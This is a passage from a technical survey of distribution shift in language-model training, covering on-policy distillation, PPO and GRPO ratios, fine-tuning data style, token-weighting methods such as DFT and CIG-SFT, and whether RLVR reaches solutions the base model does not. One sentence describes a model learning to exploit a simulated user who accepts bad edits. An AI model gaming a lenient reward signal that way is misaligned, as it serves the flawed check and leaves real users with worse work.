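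Their remedy has the student generate reasoning steps until the teacher's average token probability for a step falls below a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, which leaves room for different approaches. The method then goes back to the step where the teacher's score fell most sharply, as long as the step before it was acceptable, and the teacher writes a correct continuation from there. The training example keeps the student's faulty steps and puts the correction after them, so the student learns to recover. This improved average performance on reasoning tasks by roughly 3%.

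Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, found a similar problem in agents that use tools over several turns. They bound the gap between the ideal training objective and the practical one by two terms. One measures how far the training prefixes are from those the student would reach, and the other how unreliable the teacher is on the training prefixes. Training on prefixes closer to the student's reduces the first term but can increase the second.

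They therefore replay prefixes from recorded teacher sessions and let the student choose only the next action, which the teacher assesses. The method samples early steps more often because the teacher's and student's histories have had less time to diverge. On mathematics with a large gap between teacher and student, replay was more accurate than fully on-policy training. On search tasks, where the teacher was already reliable on the student's histories, the two methods performed about equally. Replay was also at least four times as fast per response because student training required no tool calls.

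In a conversation, the user also writes part of the prefix. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* that training on fixed conversation logs leads to the same quadratic bound, now in the number of turns. Letting the model talk to a simulated user removes the mismatch in the model's own turns, but differences between simulated and real users can also add up quadratically. For example, a simulated user may accept a bad edit that a real person would reject, and the model then learns to exploit this. Fine-tuning the simulator on real people's messages gave better results than ordinary interactive training.

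### The ratio between two policies

Density ratios between datasets require estimation, but the ratio between two language models does not, because each model computes a probability for every token. Reinforcement learning uses this ratio to get several updates from one batch of responses. Sampling is slow, so training systems often draw a large batch and split it into smaller ones. After the first update, the remaining responses come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ than the current one, $\pi_\theta$. The ratio for one token is

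$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

If an update raises a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.25, its ratio is 1.25.

An exact correction also has to account for the prefix. $r_t$ is only the output factor of $w$. The input factor is the product of the ratios of all earlier tokens in the response. Small differences compound in this product. A 1,000-token response would have a weight of $1.01^{1000}$, about 21,000, if every token had a ratio of 1.01, and about 1/23,000 if every ratio were 0.99.

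Real token ratios lie on both sides of 1 and partly cancel, but their variance still accumulates. If the ratios are independent and lognormal with a mean of 1, and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.05, then 1,000 responses of 1,000 tokens each have an effective sample size of about 82.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, leaves out the input factor and uses only the token ratio. This avoids the huge weights but treats the old policy's prefixes as if the new policy had written them. To keep the resulting error small, PPO removes the incentive to move far from the old policy. It maximises the average of

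$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A_t\big)$$

The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the outcome was than expected. When $c$ is 0.2, as it often is, the clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of 1 and its ratio has risen to 1.5. The formula gives $\min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2$, which doesn't change if the ratio rises further, so the token no longer contributes to the update. With the same ratio and an advantage of −1, the formula gives $\min(-1.5, -1.2) = -1.5$, and the update still lowers the token's probability. Clipping therefore stops changes that have already gone far enough in the desired direction, but still allows corrections in the opposite direction. It doesn't strictly limit the ratio, because updates for other tokens can still move it.

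Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from 2024, keeps the clipped ratio but changes how the advantage is calculated. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in a correct response has an advantage of 1.73, and every token in an incorrect one has −0.58.

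### Different software for sampling and training

The ratio is exact only if both probabilities describe the policies actually used. Many training systems sample responses with one program, designed for speed, and update the model with another. Chen and colleagues, for instance, sample with vLLM and train with verl. The two programs may round numbers differently or add them in a different order, so the same parameters can give slightly different probabilities. The data are then a little off-policy even before the first update.

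PPO's ratio misses this mismatch when the training program calculates both of its probabilities. At the first update the two are equal and the ratio is exactly 1, whatever probability the sampling program used. A correction known as truncated importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution to the update by another weight:

$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sample}}(y_t \mid s_t)},\ C\right)$$

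The superscripts show which program calculated the probability. If the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.25 and the training program gives 0.30, the weight is 1.2. If the two probabilities are 0.001 and 0.01, the ratio is 10, but a cap of $C=2$ reduces the weight to 2. This truncation limits the variance but adds some bias, as clipping the weights does for ordinary covariate shift. Truncation only limits how much a token counts, whereas PPO's clipping can remove the token's contribution.

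Weighting each token separately still does not correct for the mismatch in prefixes. Weighting whole responses would, but a consistent 1% difference per token would again produce weights of about 21,000 for 1,000-token responses. Many sampling programs also exclude unlikely tokens entirely to improve text quality. Neither kind of weight can correct for this, because the excluded tokens never appear in the data, even though the training program may give them positive probability.

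## Solution style in fine-tuning data, from 2023

Even when fine-tuning data covers the right prompts and prefixes, the responses in it may differ in style from what users want. This mismatch is a conditional output shift. Textbook solutions often skip steps, reasoning models may write thousands of tokens, and chatbots often answer in lists. A model fine-tuned on any of these kinds of responses learns the style along with the content.

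### What SFT learns from a mixture of styles

For a single prompt $x$, the expected SFT loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_0(\cdot\mid x)}[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = H\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the demonstrations are and does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss means lowering the divergence of the demonstrations from the model. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) also note this in *TMS*. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With enough data and a flexible enough model, SFT therefore reproduces the mixture of responses in the demonstrations.

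Suppose 70% of the demonstrations are long derivations and 30% are terse, whatever the prompt. If the model writes a long derivation with probability $q$, the choice of style adds $-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$ to the loss. This term is lowest at $q=0.7$, where it equals 0.61. If users want only terse answers, $q=0.1$ would suit them much better, but it raises the term to 1.64. More data of the same kind only brings the model closer to 70%.

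Reweighting the prompts doesn't help, because it only multiplies each prompt's divergence by a weight $w(x)$, and the 70/30 mixture still makes every divergence zero. Weighting the examples by the output factor of the density ratio would help. That factor is $0/0.7 = 0$ for long derivations and $1/0.3 \approx 3.3$ for terse ones, so this discards the long derivations and leaves 300 of every 1,000 examples. Another option is to state each solution's style in its training prompt, so that the model can learn a separate distribution for each style.

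Most prompts in fine-tuning data come with a single response, and repeated passes can make the model memorise it. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH, a set of competition problems. They measured how well the model predicted the text of held-out solutions. The loss was lowest after 1,000 steps, at 0.44, and had risen to 0.98 by step 5,000. Over the same period, the model's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 56.5% to 62.4%.

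### Copying a chatbot's style

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues relied on how easily models pick up a style. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, with varied prompts but responses in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. Most of the examples came from online forums and how-to articles. The researchers removed forum answers that were very short, very long or in the first person, and wrote 200 responses themselves.

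On 300 prompts, people rated LIMA's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and equal to or better than that of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback 65% of the time. People also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of its base LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while later training teaches it which formats to use with people.

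These comparisons measured preference, which style can influence directly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) separated style from ability. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The table shows how closely the models copied ChatGPT's style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it gives a rough upper limit on how closely any model could match that style.

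| Feature | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Fine-tuning did not improve factual accuracy. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15% after, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and so penalised conversational answers. But fine-tuning also did not improve scores on the other benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge and programming.

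When Gudibande and colleagues instead used about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers that resembled the test, the score rose to 27%, so imitation could improve performance on a task the data covered well. They argue that copying ChatGPT's abilities in general would take a far larger and more varied dataset, and that improving the base model would be more effective.

### Demonstrations close to the model's own responses

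A correct demonstration can also be hard for a particular model to learn from. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned two small models on 1,000 problems at a time, with solutions written either by people or by larger models. On MATH algebra problems, Mistral-7B reached 20.6% accuracy with human solutions and 30.2% with GPT-4's.

The effect on other tasks was larger. Before fine-tuning, Mistral solved 41.3% of the arithmetic word problems in GSM8K. After fine-tuning on algebra, it solved 26.4% when people had written the algebra solutions and 55.3% when GPT-4 had written them.

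The extra detail in GPT-4's solutions may help explain the result, but Ren and colleagues suggest that familiarity matters too. When they had GPT-4 write even more detailed, step-by-step solutions, Mistral's algebra score fell to 23.9%. They measure familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A model that gives each token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2.

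To test this, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and sorted the versions by their perplexity under the model to be trained. Training on the familiar versions of the algebra solutions, with a perplexity of 2.10, gave 30.3% accuracy, while training on the unfamiliar ones, with a perplexity of 4.66, gave 23.1%. On GSM8K, the accuracies were 60.0% and 54.7%. The versions were meant to differ only in wording, but some paraphrases may have introduced mistakes or made steps harder to follow.

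In another test, Mistral wrote the solutions and GPT-4 corrected them with as few changes as possible. These solutions were shorter than GPT-4's own, yet training on them gave 31.4% on algebra, slightly more than training on GPT-4's. On GSM8K, the corrected solutions gave 56.2% and GPT-4's gave 59.7%.

Self-distillation fine-tuning uses no stronger model. In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed a model each reference answer and asked it to write its own version. They kept the new version if it passed simple checks, such as reaching the same final answer in a maths problem, and otherwise used the reference.

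Self-distillation on GSM8K raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on that benchmark from 29.4% to 34.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 31.9%. On general instructions, GPT-4 preferred the original model's responses to those of an older OpenAI model 66.0% of the time. This fell to 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, so arithmetic training had evidently changed how the model answered unrelated requests. After self-distillation, it was 66.7%. Self-distillation only partly preserved the model's safety training. When harmful requests included text designed to bypass its safeguards, the original model handled 88.8% of them safely, compared with 65.6% after self-distillation and 54.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

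Training on a model's rewrites of human solutions can distort the mix of problems. When Ren and colleagues asked Mistral to restate human solutions in its own style, 74% of its GSM8K rewrites had the right final answer, but only 24% of its algebra rewrites did. If developers drop the failures, the hardest problems are likely to disappear from the training data. Checking only the final answer can also miss bad reasoning. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, Mistral scored lower when trained on its own correct answers (58.6%) than on human explanations (68.0%), because many of its correct answers came from unsound reasoning.

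*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduced GRAPE, which selects answers instead of rewriting them. It collects correct answers from several strong models and keeps those to which the model to be trained assigns the highest probability. On coding and mathematics tests, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 41.5% after training on the selected answers. The average was 38.8% with answers from the strongest model in the pool, which had 405 billion parameters, and 31.7% with three times as many answers chosen at random.

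Closeness can't be the only goal, because a model learns nothing on average from unfiltered samples of its own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In these studies, new information comes from the reference answer, the corrections, the stronger models or the filter. The closer the training solutions are to what the model would write itself, the less it has to change beyond learning that information.

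Khan and colleagues fine-tune a model in the usual way and save ten checkpoints during training. They then train a fresh copy mostly on responses sampled from those checkpoints, with a quarter of the weight on the reference solutions. On MATH, the new model scored 62.8%, about the same as the 62.4% from ordinary SFT, but its sampled answers to the same problem were more varied, with an entropy of 1.28 instead of 0.85.

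### Long solutions and small models

This problem became more pressing with reasoning models, which write long solutions that include checks and changes of approach. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten models on long or short solutions to the same 7,500 problems. The long solutions came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and the short ones from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The table gives the six Qwen students' average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

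| Parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8% | 19.5% | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0% | 34.2% | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | 40.3% | 43.4% | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | 48.9% | 47.2% | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | 59.2% | 54.3% | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0% | 59.3% | +13.7 |

The Llama students with one and three billion parameters also learned better from short solutions, while the two with eight and 70 billion learned better from long ones. The choice of teacher mattered less for small students. The smallest Qwen model learned better from a three-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 72 billion, but the Qwen student with three billion parameters learned almost equally well from both.

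Model size explains only part of the loss. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics lost much less from training on long solutions than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suggest that limited knowledge of the subject is a major cause of the loss.

The three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9% when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, more than with either kind alone. Some of the gain may be noise, since one of the five tests has only 40 problems and another only 30. By contrast, *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites Luo and colleagues, who found that even a small amount of long-solution data sharply reduced small students' performance.

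### Wording and structure

"Style" covers both wording and the way a model works through a problem. If $a(x,s)$ is the model's accuracy on problem $x$ when it answers in style $s$, its overall accuracy is

$$P(\text{correct}\mid x) = \sum_s \pi_\theta(s\mid x)\,a(x,s)$$

Choosing between "therefore" and "so" leaves $a$ unchanged, so the mixture doesn't affect accuracy, though a shift in wording may annoy users. Checking a result or trying another method can change $a$, so a shift in the mixture of these structures can affect which problems the model solves.

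The effect of structure depends on the model. Judging by Li and colleagues' figures, asking for terse answers would lower the largest student's accuracy but could raise the smallest's. The accuracy for each style also depends on the rest of the training data. The three-billion-parameter student scored 40.3% when trained only on long solutions and 43.4% when trained only on short ones. Weighting these accuracies for a mixture of 20% long and 80% short solutions gives $0.2\times40.3 + 0.8\times43.4 = 42.8\%$, about three points less than the student scored when trained on that mixture.

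Li and colleagues found that training on long solutions most strongly changed the model's ranking of words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which they class as speaking style. In a long derivation, however, "wait" often comes just before the model checks a step, so it can be part of the reasoning as well as the style. A student model that copies the word without learning to check produces a longer answer without the benefit of checking.

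Ren and colleagues' paraphrases suggest that wording alone can still affect learning. A harmless synonym that the model gives a probability of 0.02 has a loss of 3.9, while a decisive step with a probability of 0.6 has a loss of only 0.5. Much of the training signal can therefore go into changing the model's word choice.

### Giving improbable tokens less weight

Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), introduced by Yongliang Wu and colleagues in 2025, reduces the influence of such tokens. It multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability $p$ for that token and treats this weight as a constant when computing the gradient:

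$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\mathrm{sg}[p]\,\log p$$

Here $\mathrm{sg}$ marks the quantity held constant. Since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the weight cancels the factor $1/p$ that makes low-probability tokens influential in ordinary SFT. The upward push on the token's raw score is $1-p$ in SFT and $p(1-p)$ in DFT, so for a token with $p=0.01$, the push is a hundred times smaller in DFT. Focal loss instead reduces the weight of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability.

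DFT no longer reproduces the mixture in the data. Suppose a single token determines whether a response is long or terse. In the 70/30 example, DFT's updates raise $0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$, which is highest at $q=1$, so with enough training the model would write long derivations every time. DFT can suppress unusual wording, but it makes the mismatch worse if users want the less common style.

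In June 2026, Xie, Ban and colleagues, in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, described many such methods by the next-token distribution towards which they push the model:

$$Q = \gamma\,\delta_y + (1-\gamma)\,\tilde\pi$$

The term $\delta_y$ puts all probability on the demonstrated token, $\gamma$ is how much to trust that token, and $\tilde\pi$ spreads the remaining probability over alternatives. Ordinary SFT has $\gamma=1$. DFT sets $\gamma$ to $p$ and uses the model's current distribution as $\tilde\pi$, so its target probability for the demonstrated token is $p + (1-p)p$. If $p$ is 0.1, the immediate target is 0.19 under DFT and 1 under SFT.

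This shows a weakness of DFT. A low $p$ may mean that the token is an odd choice, or that the model hasn't learned something it should. DFT reduces the token's influence on training in both cases and provides no alternative. Xie, Ban and colleagues' method, Target-SFT, keeps $\gamma=p$ but makes $\tilde\pi$ a blend of the model's distribution and a teacher's. The teacher is usually the instruction-tuned version of the same model.

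The table shows average accuracy in five of their ten settings. NuminaMath and OpenR1 are sets of mathematics problems with solutions.

| Model | Training data | SFT | DFT | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 16.7% | 32.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | OpenR1 | 19.7% | 39.0% | 41.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 23.9% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OpenR1 | 40.6% | 32.2% | 49.5% |
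| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 47.4% | 38.6% | 47.7% |

DFT beat SFT in eight of the ten settings but lost by more than eight points in the other two. On OpenR1, the smaller Qwen model did much better with DFT and the larger one with SFT. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that larger students benefit more from unfamiliar solutions. Target-SFT had the highest average in every setting, though it also used extra information from the teacher. Ordinary distillation used the same teacher and did worse, so the teacher alone doesn't explain the result.

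The alternatives can also come from the model before fine-tuning. In *Ambient LLMs*, Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) address small datasets, from which models easily pick up too much of a particular style. They add a penalty to the SFT loss for departing from the pretrained model. Before comparing the two models, they divide both models' raw scores by a temperature $T$, which flattens the probabilities.

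For example, suppose the fine-tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the pretrained model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. At $T=4$, these become 0.63 and 0.37 for the fine-tuned model, and 0.45 and 0.55 for the pretrained one. The penalty measures the divergence of the pretrained distribution from the fine-tuned one, which falls from 1.03 to 0.07. Fine-tuning can therefore change the relative probabilities of tokens fairly freely, but the penalty rises if it nearly rules out tokens that were plausible under the pretrained model. On instruction-following tests, this gave an average relative improvement of 8% to 20% over ordinary SFT.

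Weights can also depend on a token's role. In a solution with 400 tokens of reasoning and a five-token answer, the answer makes up about 1% of the loss terms. *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Kou and colleagues, 2025) reports training models only on the answer tokens, with the reasoning still visible as context. This raised accuracy for four of five models but made the models less reliable at producing the required structure. On GSM8K, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model marked off its reasoning and answer correctly in 59% of responses, compared with 99.8% after training on all tokens. Shi and colleagues therefore train on whole responses first, then on the answers alone.

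### When the improbable token is the lesson

In October 2026, Gu, Niu and colleagues raised the same objection to methods like DFT in *What Should SFT Learn?*, arguing that an improbable token may be the decision the demonstration is meant to teach. They add that a probable token may be useful or may just finish a phrase.

Their test asks how much the problem itself helps to predict the token. A frozen copy of the original model computes the token's probability twice, each time after the same earlier part of the solution. One calculation includes the problem, which gives $p_0$, and the other leaves it out, which gives $p_0^-$. The score is

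$$c = \frac{\log p_0 - \log p_0^-}{-\log p_0^-}$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the problem doesn't make the token more likely, and close to 1 if the problem removes almost all the uncertainty. Their method, CIG-SFT, then weights the token's loss by

$$\frac{p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}{1 + p\,(e^{c/\lambda}-1)}$$

where $p$ is the current model's probability for the token and $\lambda$ is 0.3 in the main experiments. A higher score increases the weight, while the dependence on $p$ keeps each update close to what the model already does. The table applies the formula to three invented tokens at the start of training, when $p = p_0$.

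| Token | Probability with the problem | Probability without it | Weight in DFT | Weight in CIG-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word that completes a stock phrase | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Step that this problem calls for | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Fact that the model doesn't know | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

DFT weights the stock phrase more than four times as heavily as the useful step, while CIG-SFT weights the step more heavily.

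Gu and colleagues trained two Qwen mathematics models on 30,000 problems and tested them on six benchmarks, with 16 responses to each problem. The seven-billion-parameter model averaged 19.7% accuracy with SFT, 31.7% with DFT and 38.5% with CIG-SFT. The best competing method, which takes its weights from the frozen original model, reached 36.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 31.5% with CIG-SFT, compared with 28.0% and 30.5% with two reinforcement-learning methods. The differences were smaller in programming, where SFT scored 32.8%, DFT 34.2% and CIG-SFT 35.4%.

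Much of the improvement seems to come from the score. When Gu and colleagues removed it, accuracy in the smaller mathematics model fell from 31.5% to 21.9%. When they computed it with the changing model instead of the frozen one, accuracy fell to 6.9%.

But the score still depends on the original model's probabilities. As the last row of the table shows, a token gets no weight if the problem doesn't make it more likely under that model, even if the token is correct and new. Zhao and colleagues say that a central use of outside demonstrations is to add behaviour that a model would not reliably produce by itself. CIG-SFT can help when the problem already makes a step somewhat more likely under the original model, but when it doesn't, ordinary SFT still gives the step's tokens full weight.

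## Whether reinforcement learning reaches solutions the base model does not, from 2025

Fine-tuning data can contain steps that a model would never write itself, but in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains only on its own responses. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR can teach a model to solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) could not solve even with many attempts.

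### What the reward does to the policy

Many RLVR methods maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a prompt $x$, let $q$ be the base model's policy, $\pi$ the new policy, and $R(x,y)$ a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive the best policy when each question can be adjusted separately:

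$$\frac{\pi_\beta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} = \frac{e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y q(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta R(x,y)}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $R = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log\frac{\pi_\beta}{q} + \log Z\big)$. Substituting this into the objective gives $\frac{1}{\beta}\big(\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)\big)$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ maximizes the objective.

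The new policy is the old one with the probability of every correct response multiplied by $e^\beta$ and all probabilities then rescaled to sum to 1. The odds of a correct answer therefore rise by a factor of $e^\beta$. If the base model is right 1% of the time, its odds are 1 to 99, and $e^\beta = 99$ raises its accuracy to 50%. But a response with probability zero under the base model stays at zero, whatever its reward.

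Correct responses also keep their proportions to each other. If nine in ten correct solutions used algebra before training, nine in ten still do afterwards. And since accuracy can't fall on any question, the chance of at least one correct answer in a given number of attempts can't fall either, though in real training it often does.

### Small probabilities and sampling budgets

A language model gives every token some probability unless the sampling settings exclude it, so looking for a probability of exactly zero is the wrong test. Wu and colleagues used a common setting, top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and drops the rest.

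In practice, a solution counts as available if it turns up in the number of samples that someone can afford. If each response is correct with probability $s$, the chance of at least one correct response in $n$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

A solution with a probability of one in a million appears in 1,000 samples about 0.1% of the time, and in a million samples about 63% of the time. We can learn little about probabilities this small from failures. If all 8,192 samples are wrong, the 95% upper limit on $s$ is still about one in 2,700.

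The budget also limits training, because training can't reward a response that the model hasn't sampled. Under the formula, a one-in-a-million solution can reach a probability of 50% if $e^\beta$ is about a million, but the model may never sample that solution within the budget.

### Base models with many attempts

Researchers usually measure the range of problems a model can solve with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after RLVR. For mathematics, it used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

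With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models. The base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, reinforcement learning raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

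Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that the models rarely got right. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The programming results followed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

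They also found that the base model gave the trained model's responses probabilities comparable to those of its own most likely responses. They conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions easier to sample and adds no new ones. But this check covered only two problems, and a high average probability per token doesn't rule out a few decisive tokens that the base model would almost never choose.

The reward-tilting formula can't explain why pass@k fell, because under it pass@k never falls. A plausible cause is that the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose one method solves nine problems out of ten, another solves only the tenth, and the model can't match its method to the problem. If it chooses between them at random, pass@1 is 50% and pass@10 is 99.9%. If training makes it use the first method 99% of the time, pass@1 rises to 89%, but pass@10 falls to 91%. The model now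 applies the same strong preference between methods to all ten problems, much as a misspecified model fits a straight line to points that need a curve.

In Yue and colleagues' tests, less varied output explained only part of the gap between the trained model and its base model. Sampling more randomly from the trained model, until its output was as varied as the base model's, helped slightly but did not close the gap. A penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Unlike the models trained with RLVR, a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning fine-tuned on solutions from that much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every number of attempts.

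### Support kept, gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared models question by question because an average can hide which questions a model gained and which it lost. A question is in a model's empirical support if at least one of the model's sampled responses passes the check. Support for a question is kept if both the base model and the trained model succeed, gained if only the trained model does, and lost if only the base model does.

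They sampled 4,096 or 8,192 responses per mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 per question on most other tests. The OLMo comparison used 256 responses and covered only mathematics.

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
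| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. Some of this turnover is due to chance, because a question that a model solves once in 8,000 attempts may appear in its support in one run but not the next. Chance alone could easily produce Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses, but not ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses.

The base models had also solved most questions already, so training had fewer questions to gain than to lose. ProRL solved 5.7% of the questions its base model had missed and failed 6.8% of those the base model had solved. For OLMo, both rates were about 12%. Coverage still shrank, but these rates don't suggest that training is much more likely to lose a solution than to find one.

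Wu and colleagues also trained the same Qwen mathematics model on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of the problems with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for the SFT model. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.2%, the SFT model 66.9% and the base model 63.2%. SFT kept or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four.

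The length of training also mattered. Between steps 30 and 300 of a DAPO run on another model, the number of olympiad problems gained fell from 13 to 5, while the number lost rose from 22 to 61. On two harder benchmarks, coverage was above its starting level at some intermediate checkpoints but below it at the end.

### Prolonged training

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced ProRL, the best-known attempt to show that reinforcement learning does reach new solutions. They argued that earlier runs were too short, and that longer training on more varied tasks lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't, even with extensive sampling. They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

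*Scaling Up RL* (2025), another report on prolonged training, found that simply extending one run caused a sharp drop on competitive programming problems. The remedy was to restart the optimiser and replace the reference policy, the model from which the penalty measures distance. Each reset changes $q$ in the tilting formula, so gains can compound across rounds. If each of three rounds multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 100, a one-in-a-million solution would reach even odds, though a solution with a probability of exactly zero would stay at zero.

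Wu and colleagues tested ProRL on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program generates and checks. The table shows the percentage of questions solved in three tasks, by number of attempts.

| Task | Model | 1 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family relationships | Base | 14 | 68 | 90 | 100 |
| | ProRL | 84 | 86 | 86 | 88 |
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | Base | 0 | 4 | 25 | 41 |
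| | ProRL | 88 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Boxnet | Base | 2 | 10 | 19 | 25 |
| | ProRL | 10 | 24 | 29 | 37 |

The first task fits Yue and colleagues' account, and the other two fit ProRL's. But the base model reached 90% on graph colouring with 4,096 attempts, so "cannot solve" meant "rarely solves" on that task. On boxnet, the ProRL model still led the base model by 49% to 35% at 16,384 attempts.

Wu and colleagues suggest that training may produce such gains by making the model better at coordinating partial skills or by teaching it the answer format the checker requires. They had already adjusted the prompts and the checker to accept more of the base model's answers, so format should explain less of the difference in their evaluation than in ProRL's original one.

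NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from prolonged training with ProRL shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or began to fall. It proposes increasing the number of rollouts, the responses sampled during training, as the next step.

### New procedures from known steps

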